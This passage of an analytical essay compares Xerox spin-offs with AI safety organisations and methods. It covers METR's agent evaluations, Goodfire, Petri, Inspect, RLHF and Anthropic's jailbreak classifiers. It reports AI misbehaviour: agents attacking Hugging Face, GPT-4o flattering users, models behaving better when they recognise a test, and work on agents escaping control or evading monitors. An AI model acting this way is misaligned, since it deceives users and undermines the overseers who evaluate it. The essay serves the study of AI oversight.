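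| Corporate funds, investments with a strategic fit | 39.3% |

Corporate funds invested in slightly older companies, which could explain some of their advantage. After Gompers and Lerner adjusted for age, stage, industry and location, corporate investments without a strategic fit did no better than others. Their estimates imply that the odds of going public were about 1.4 times as high for a corporate investment with a strategic fit as for an independent fund's investment (e^0.33 ≈ 1.39).

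A higher success rate did not necessarily mean higher returns, because corporate funds paid more for their investments. The companies they backed were valued at an average of $28.5 million just before the investment, compared with $18.1 million for those backed by independent funds. Corporate funds still paid more after adjustment for the type of company. They may have overpaid or expected other benefits, such as learning about new technology.

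In a comment published with the study, the economist Michael Weisbach raised a selection problem. If companies start funds only when they expect them to be profitable, it is unclear how corporate funds should compare with independent ones. He also considered Xerox's fund, XTV, an obvious outlier.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Gompers and Lerner measured whether a start-up worked in the same field as its parent. A document software start-up backed by a copier company would count as close even if its prices, partners and sales channels were very different. Gompers and Lerner note that XTV's successes, including Documentum and Document Sciences, were in businesses closely related to document processing. Documentum used what Xerox knew about customers but let those customers keep their own computers.

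The parent company's control probably matters too. Financing rounds in the sample had about four investors on average, so a corporate fund was usually one backer among several. Xerox, by contrast, began as the main owner of many of its ventures. A company's knowledge of the field could help it choose good start-ups, but too much control could stop them from finding a better business model.

This would explain both results, but Gompers and Lerner had no information on how much freedom each fund had or how it paid its managers. They suggest that funds without a clear strategic focus may also have had less independence and paid their managers less. If so, some of the apparent benefit of investing in companies related to the parent's business came from those funds being better run.

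### What departures do to inventors and parents

Leaving Xerox seems to have changed what some inventors worked on. In *Cool Again! Spin-Outs and the Rejuvenation of Old-Timers*, Cirillo, Valentini and Brusoni (2011) compared 136 inventors who joined Xerox spin-offs with 226 of their co-inventors who stayed. Using patents from 1975 to 2008, they measured how much of each inventor's later work fell into new patent classes. The inventors who moved explored new fields more, and the effect was stronger for those who had spent longer at Xerox.

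Cirillo and colleagues argue that long-serving inventors gain more from leaving because they have absorbed more of the beliefs and routines that people in an organisation gradually come to share. These beliefs and routines resemble a dominant logic, except that they apply to researchers as well as managers.

The study does not settle whether leaving caused the change. More adventurous inventors may have been more willing to move, although the researchers used several statistical methods to allow for this. A spin-off may also move its staff into a new field because it sells to a new market. The study counted wholly owned subsidiaries, such as PARC after 2002, as spin-offs, so some inventors could change employers without changing offices. Patents in new fields are also not necessarily worth more.

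Departures can be a sign that the parent company is already in trouble. Fairchild and Olds Motor Works, an early American car maker, were both in decline when most of their spin-offs left. In Klepper and Thompson's model, misleading information leads a company to make poor choices, which lower its performance and drive out an expert employee. Gompers and colleagues found that companies produced more start-ups when their sales growth slowed, but the effect was small. Moving from the bottom quarter of growth rates to the top quarter reduced the estimated level of start-up creation by only 4.6%.

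Letting an invention go can also be sensible. Gompers and colleagues cite research by Antoinette Schoar, who found that when companies diversified into unrelated businesses, their existing businesses became less productive. Xerox might therefore have been right to concentrate on copiers even if someone else could make a fortune from Ethernet.

Companies may even create too many spin-offs. Mella-Barral and Sabourian argue in *Repeated Innovations and Excessive Spin-Offs* (2023) that companies can put inventions that are far from their own technology into independent firms and capture the value through the stock market. When companies compete repeatedly to innovate, they create more of these firms than is efficient, especially early in an industry's life. This argument applies to ventures that Xerox planned and owned, such as those under XTV, but not to 3Com, in which Xerox had no shares.

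### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations can apply to the same venture at different times. In the case of SynOptics, the disagreement theory can explain why the founders left Xerox, the business-model account can explain how their company grew, and Teece's theory can explain why it later lost so much of its market to competitors.

The training explanation is also compatible with the business-model one, but it weakens the case against Xerox. Researchers in Silicon Valley would probably have started some companies even if Xerox had judged every invention correctly, so not all thirty-five departures should be counted as Xerox's mistakes.

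Christensen's explanation overlaps with Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's business-model explanation because a company's choice of customers is part of its business model. There is no need to choose between them for an invention such as the laser printer, but Xerox's trouble with document software slightly favors the business-model explanation.

The explanations disagree most about whether Xerox should have kept more of the inventions. If running unrelated businesses would have damaged its copier business, managers could have had good reasons to turn down valuable ideas. Xerox could still have kept shares in more of the new companies, as it did with SynOptics.

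## AI safety methods that moved to a separate organisation

AI safety methods are ways to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely. Some test what a system can do or study how it works inside, and others train it to behave differently.

Xerox's spin-offs mainly needed a way to earn money from their technology. AI safety testers also need outsiders to trust that they report results honestly, which is difficult when the tester is the company that built the system.

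### METR and tests of what AI agents can do

METR is an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded for theoretical research. Beth Barnes led the team. She and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI. In early 2023 the team tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself or acquire money without human help.

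Later that year the team, then called ARC Evals, announced that its "incubation period" was ending and it would become a separate nonprofit. Barnes and her staff moved together and took the name METR. ARC had planned the separation, so METR's departure was more like those of the companies in Xerox's venture fund than like Adobe's, although METR, as a nonprofit, had no shares for ARC to keep.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and give the same tasks to an AI agent. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. The curve treats each doubling of task length as an equal step. If an agent has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks, the 50% point is at two hours, which is two doublings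 from each. The two hours are a person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

OpenAI lists the time horizon among the outside tests of its GPT-5 model. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment of the risk that agents inside their companies might escape control. METR has expanded from measuring what agents can do to studying whether they might act against their developers' wishes, and whether anyone would notice. It also investigates incidents, and in 2026 it examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

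Donors pay for nearly all of METR's work, though it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it accepts a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Barnes earlier wrote that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

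Under METR's business model, donors therefore pay for work that is meant to benefit the public and governments. 3Com could sell a network card to anyone with a PC, but METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, and donors cannot buy that access.

### Have developers changed what they do?

METR's widest influence has probably been on the safety policies that developers publish. It designed a prototype policy under which a company decides in advance which safeguards to add once tests show its models have reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. METR reports that many developers now have policies based on this idea. But a company can publish a policy without changing how it trains or releases its models.

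Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone could download and modify, OpenAI estimated how dangerous someone could make them through further training. METR reviewed the method in 2025, and OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had applied, with its reasons.

METR (2025) had planned to describe how OpenAI's final paper differed from an earlier draft, as part of its account of how OpenAI responded to a request for clearer danger thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and reports that its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost information that could have helped them judge what the review achieved.

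### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so the company would show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but could require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

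Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from an early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This was a much broader scope than the categories Anthropic had described in October. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

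Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, which makes METR's independence especially important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

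METR's origins have also created an awkward connection. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and that people from the leading developers were well suited to evaluating models.

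*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. A ban on donations from AI companies' employees does not address this. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. His evidence shows that the connections exist, but not that they have changed any of METR's findings. He is concerned with public trust in the evaluators as well as actual influence.

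METR's dependence on access looks like the more serious problem. If a donor had a conflict of interest, METR could look for another donor, but only Anthropic can provide most of the evidence about what happens inside Anthropic.

OpenAI has offered less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR may set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

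Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

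Some testers take developers' money. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that payment did not depend on their findings. METR avoids that conflict of interest, though it would still lose its access if a developer ended the arrangement.

### Goodfire and the business of looking inside models

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath started Goodfire in 2024 to sell interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. McGrath had worked on the subject at Google DeepMind. AI developers and academics had already published much of the science, including their methods.

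One of these methods deals with the long lists of numbers that a language model produces as it processes each word. A single number seldom corresponds to a single idea, because the model spreads many ideas across the same numbers. In 2023 Anthropic and a separate group of researchers each published a way to untangle them with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large set of patterns and rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few of them:

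list of numbers ≈ weight 1 × pattern 1 + weight 2 × pattern 2 + …

For any given word, nearly all the patterns have a weight of zero. If one pattern appears mainly in text about medical advice, an engineer can raise or lower its weight and see how the model's answers change. But the weighted sum of patterns is only an approximation, and some patterns have no clear meaning, so the method can miss things a developer would want to know.

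Goodfire's first main product was Ember, a platform for this kind of work. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors in a funding round less than a year after the company started. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Investors and customers fund Goodfire, whereas METR relies on donors.

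By then Goodfire was promoting a "model design environment", which it used with customers to improve their models and monitor them in use. Its current product, Silico, includes an agent that plans and runs experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. The business has therefore moved beyond examining models towards helping customers build them. This makes commercial sense because a company may pay more for a better model than for a report about its risks. It also makes Goodfire less like an independent inspector, since it could be assessing models it helped to design.

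OpenAI became interested in Goodfire in 2026, while its staff were trying to understand why its systems had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for the company, at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

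The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata had studied interpretability at OpenAI with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI was therefore considering paying a very large sum for a company in a field that its own researchers had helped to start. The case resembles Xerox's, but OpenAI had kept doing interpretability research, and much of Goodfire's value came from later work by other people.

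In the OpenAI pilot, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes it because OpenAI will get more help with interpretability.

The arrangement creates conflicts of interest in two directions. Goodfire might avoid embarrassing OpenAI in the hope of more business or a better takeover offer. But OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate would not prevent the second conflict, because here a competitor of that company has invested in the evaluator.

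OpenAI's interest in acquiring Goodfire shows that a leading developer valued its work. There is much less evidence that any developer has trained or released a model differently because of that work, and the OpenAI pilot is too recent to have changed much.

### Petri, Inspect and the need for a neutral owner

Petri is free software for testing how a model behaves. A researcher describes a situation, and an AI model called the auditor acts it out with the model under test, for example by playing its user. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. Researchers can try many situations without writing every conversation by hand.

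Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 after developing it through a programme for visiting researchers. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes tools for testing AI (Signal and Syntax, *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic wanted other companies to regard the results as neutral and credible. Anthropic announced no transfer of staff and did not say how Petri's upkeep would be funded.

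The need for independence hardly appears as a reason for a move in the Xerox cases. Anthropic was already using Petri and saw its value. But rivals might suspect that a test from Anthropic favoured its own Claude models, just as printer makers might have hesitated to depend on Xerox for their software. Users want a test to be independent, so a separate owner can make it more useful even if its developers would have looked after it well.

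Neutral ownership solves only part of this problem, because Petri's auditor and judge are AI models and users still have to decide whose models to trust with the test. A new version of Petri tries to make the tests more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Users can now run the tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that the tested model would have in real use.

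Petri has clearly affected practice at Anthropic, which has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentions its use in a collaboration with OpenAI. But these uses all began before the hand-over, so the new owner cannot take credit for them. Better evidence would be a rival developer that started using Petri after the hand-over and changed a model because of the results.

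The founders of Meridian Labs, Petri's new owner, include JJ Allaire, who created another free testing tool, Inspect. Inspect does the routine work of giving a model its tasks and tools, recording what it does and scoring the result. The UK AI Security Institute made it public in May 2024. In a comment published by the institute, METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Inspect's contributors include leading developers and other governments' safety institutes, so it had gained wide support while a government body was responsible for it.

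It is now less clear who is responsible for Inspect. Anthropic describes it as one of Meridian Labs' tools, but the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, still lists the institute as its author. A London nonprofit, Generality Labs, maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect.

That collection also shows why such tools need an owner with staff. Generality Labs accepts changes to the code of *inspect-evals 0.30.0* only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and send supporting records, but Generality Labs still has to check them. Adobe could fund its software from royalties, but these free testing tools bring in no comparable income to pay for this work.

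### Anthropic as a new home and a new competitor

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former colleagues, including Olah and people who had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Dario Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. This resembles Klepper and Thompson's account of experts who leave after failing to persuade their managers.

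Anthropic's founders brought their knowledge of how to build large language models as well as their safety research. The company began without a product and started selling its Claude models in 2023. Customers and investors, including Amazon and Google, now pay for both its safety work and its development of more powerful models.

One reading is that Anthropic was a better place for safety research than OpenAI, which its founders had left. Anthropic continued Olah's interpretability work, published the first safety policy of the kind METR had proposed, and developed Petri. It may also have influenced OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Altman promised access for outside evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge. NPR also links Altman's promise to the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators less access than Altman promised, so competition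 may have changed OpenAI's public commitments more than its practice.

The other reading is that Anthropic's founders created another competitor in a race to build dangerous technology. METR found in its November assessment that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its own model development. NPR reports that this raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that could build more powerful AI by itself. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, one fewer company might have been pushing towards that point, though OpenAI might also have moved faster with their help.

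Both readings can be right. Anthropic let METR examine its research closely, then removed much of the evidence because it might help competitors. A company that sold no AI models would have had less reason to keep that evidence secret, but it would also have had no such research for METR to examine.

It is hard to say which effect is larger, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic as a rival. Dates can help with narrower questions. For example, if OpenAI had planned a safeguard before Anthropic introduced one, competition from Anthropic would be a poor explanation for it.

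### Which cases are spin-offs?

The table applies Chesbrough's three conditions for a spin-off to the AI cases.

| Case | Method came from the parent | Researcher moved with it | New organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, from ARC | Yes, the whole team | Yes, a nonprofit | Spin-off, if nonprofits count |
| Goodfire | No single parent | Several staff came from developers, but the main methods were public | Yes | Not a spin-off |
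| Petri | Yes, from Anthropic | None announced | No, Meridian Labs already existed | Hand-over |
| Inspect | Yes, from the UK AI Security Institute | Yes, its creator | Partly, because the institute is still named as author | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes, from OpenAI | Yes, several founders | Yes | Spin-off |

METR doesn't count as a spin-off if the new organisation has to be a company, as it did in Chesbrough's survey. But that condition was meant to make a technology easy to follow, and a technology is just as easy to follow in a nonprofit. Petri is more like the document editor at Microsoft that grew out of Charles Simonyi's work at PARC. Both technologies moved into an existing organisation, but Anthropic arranged Petri's transfer, and no researcher is known to have moved with it.

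METR and Anthropic are the clearest spin-offs, but neither fits the business-model explanation well. ARC had no profitable product that could have biased it against METR's tests. OpenAI kept developing large language models after Anthropic's founders left, and the two companies now sell similar products to similar customers. Anthropic is more like the chip makers that spun off from Fairchild and competed with it.

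## AI safety methods that stayed with the developer, and the limits of the comparison

METR and Anthropic took safety work out of the organisations where it began, but other safety methods came into use at the organisations that developed them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, began as safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind and became a standard step in making chatbots. Anthropic developed constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and still runs them on its own models.

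### Human feedback, from backflips to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually writes a formula for the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write one. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with human judgement in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained to earn a high score from that model. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

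The reward model gives each option a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which was good at continuing a text but often failed to do what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a first round of training, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language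 model to score well on it, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model might have learned strange answers that scored well only because of errors in the reward model.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

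OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in a similar way. Other developers adopted the method, and many now use AI models to make some of the comparisons. Many also add other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as rewarding a model when its code passes a test.

Several inventors of the method who co-wrote the 2017 paper later changed jobs. Christiano founded ARC, Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Leike went to OpenAI and then Anthropic. OpenAI kept using the method after they left, and its rivals could learn it from the published papers and from people they hired.

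### Constitutional classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its first version. Staff wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Language models then produced many examples that followed or broke the rules, and the classifiers learned from these. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

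One classifier checked each request, and another checked the model's answer as it was being written and could stop it partway. They were meant to prevent jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse.

The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to a statement by Anthropic reproduced in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that they also required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

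In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a much cheaper version. It works in two stages:

- A small calculation called a linear probe runs on every conversation. It takes the numbers that Claude has already produced inside its network while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness.
- If the score is high enough, a separate classifier, built from a small Claude model, examines the conversation. The system then combines both scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

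The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses most of what Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a typical model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system marked about 500 for refusal. Some of those 500 may have been dangerous, so the system wrongly marked at most 0.05% of queries. The table compares this system with an updated version of the original design and two intermediate ones.

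| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both using separate classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

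The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. If the original design added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add about 0.8% (23.7% × 0.035). The fall in refusals is less impressive than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the updated version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

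The evidence on safety is also thinner than the table suggests. A serious failure meant a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the original design and one in about 198,000 queries to the newest. At the original rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The newest system is probably safer than the original, but these numbers can't show that it is safer than the intermediate ones. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the newest system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions.

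### A laser printer and a running cost

Xerox's laser printer succeeded inside the company because it suited the copier business, and human feedback training suited OpenAI's business in much the same way. OpenAI was already selling access to language models, and the training made them more useful to the same customers at little extra cost, so managers had reason to want it even if they did not care about safety.

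Human feedback training changed OpenAI's business more than the laser printer changed Xerox's, because ChatGPT, which was trained this way, took OpenAI into the new business of selling monthly subscriptions to the public. OpenAI was freer than Xerox to make this change because it had no profitable older product that subscriptions would have hurt.

The classifiers fit the comparison less well. They use computing that Anthropic could sell, and blocking a harmless request annoys the customer. Customers had not asked for them, but Anthropic began using them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under a safety policy that required stronger protection once the company could no longer rule out that a model might help someone make weapons.

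The 914 copier is a closer precedent. Haloid paid for the copier's repairs, so it demanded better parts. Anthropic likewise pays for the computing its classifiers use, and it loses goodwill when they block too much. Its staff could redesign the classifiers and the model together, and they cut the computing cost by more than 95%.

The two methods therefore support part of the business-model explanation. A method that helps sell the developer's product does not need to move to another organization, and even one that costs money can survive if the developer considers it necessary. But the explanation was about companies that sold technology to willing buyers, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for AI safety.

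| Assumption | Xerox's successful spin-offs | Human feedback training | Constitutional classifiers | Outside safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will pay for it | Yes | Yes, as part of a better chatbot | The developer, as a cost | Mostly donors so far |
| It works without the parent's help | Largely, once Xerox had let the technology go | No, it changes the model itself | The first version could; the newest cannot | Only in part |
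| The buyer gets the benefit | Yes | Mostly | Mostly the public | Mostly the public |
| Independence makes it more credible | Rarely an issue | Little | Little for running it, more for testing it | Yes |
| Profit is a fair measure of success | Usually | No | No | No |

### Who would pay

A safety method with no natural buyer can still have a market if a rule requires it, and some of these rules come from the developers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, which gave the teams that build them an almost guaranteed customer, although OpenAI can change that requirement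 because it wrote the framework.

Laws are harder for a company to change. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent American state laws require developers to publish their safety practices, but says that transparency alone is no longer enough and calls for more. A duty to publish creates work for lawyers and the developer's own safety staff, but much less business for outside testers.

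In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles that would change this. Amodei wants developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks whenever they begin training a model or using it internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory testing. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two principles would limit how far AI can be used to improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

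Under such a law, a licensed tester would no longer depend on donors or on a developer's goodwill. Regulation also helped Documentum, but its drug-company customers wanted software that worked, whereas a developer that has to buy a safety test may prefer the one its model is most likely to pass.

The market would also be small, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A tester that displeased one of them could lose much of its income. Adobe depended heavily on Apple in its early years, but it could also sell to dozens of other printer makers.

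No such law exists yet. American legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate.

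The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that OpenAI published in June. It finds that OpenAI explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how risks would be measured, where the thresholds would lie or who would do the assessing. Even a willing Congress would still have to write those missing rules, which would create the demand for testers.

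### Access to the model

Robert Metcalfe needed only a licence and his own knowledge to start designing Ethernet products, and Documentum's founders used none of PARC's code. An AI safety team that leaves a developer can also take its knowledge, but it loses access to the developer's model.

Human feedback training changes a model's weights (its parameters), so it requires access to them. An outside firm can collect and sell the preference data, and a developer can let customers do limited training through its own service, but the developer still decides what the final model is like.

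The classifiers have become harder to separate from the developer as they have improved. The first version read only text, so in principle another company could have run it for several developers. The newest starts with a probe that reads Claude's internal activations, which nobody outside Anthropic can see without permission. The probe also has to fit the model it reads, so each new model needs new probe weights. This design gave Anthropic a safeguard that uses much less compute, but a supplier without access to the model could not offer it.

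Ethernet, by contrast, became cheaper through an open standard. A similar standard for reading a model's internal numbers might let independent suppliers compete, but developers would have to share information they guard closely. When a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can train and probe the model freely, though users can also run it without safeguards.

Testing has only partly stayed with the developer. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but the answers reveal little about how the developer trained it or uses it internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper also says that even the best outside assessments of AI still lack features that are normal in older industries, such as independent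 auditors who make extensive use of non-public information.

A separate organisation is therefore easiest to run when its methods need only text or published models. A team that leaves to work on other methods has to negotiate with the developer for access.

### Who gets the benefit

A company that bought a network card from 3Com got a faster way to share files. Human feedback training also mostly benefits the customer, which is why it only partly makes a model safe. Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed a user's instructions even when this could cause harm.

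People can also prefer things that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Training a model on customers' approval suits a business very well, so someone needs to watch for cases where approval and safety conflict.

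Most of the benefit of blocking weapon instructions goes to people who have never used Claude. They cannot pay Anthropic for it, and a customer gains little by choosing a safer developer if an attacker can use another one. Moving the classifiers that block these instructions to a new company would not fix this, because its only likely customers would be developers with the same incentives.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own money on how safe a model is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard halves that chance. The expected damage falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so an insurer that covered it all could cut the annual premium by up to $50 million. The developer would then have a commercial reason to buy the safeguard.

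This arrangement would work less well for the worst harms. If the insurer could pay out only $1 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss would fall only from $10 million to $5 million. The other $45 million of benefit would go to potential victims and would not lower the premium. Insurance could therefore create a good market for preventing ordinary accidents while paying far too little for protection against catastrophes.

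### Independence and the shelved model

Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, left the company and founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote outside audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that it makes no sense for companies to "check their own homework", whether or not AI turns out to be unusually dangerous. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses AVERI's case for examining the whole company instead of one model at a time. A test of a finished model can miss careless practice elsewhere, such as in how staff use unreleased models.

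Amodei makes a similar admission about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages. He writes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A safety company that is separate from AI developers may still not be independent of them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. This is probably the clearest business model for a for-profit safety company. AI Frontiers objects to letting developers pick their own auditors, because auditors would have a reason to be lenient to win business. Financial auditing has had the same problem. A government could reduce it by assigning the auditors itself, or by withdrawing licences from those that miss serious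 faults, though it would need enough expertise to notice those faults.

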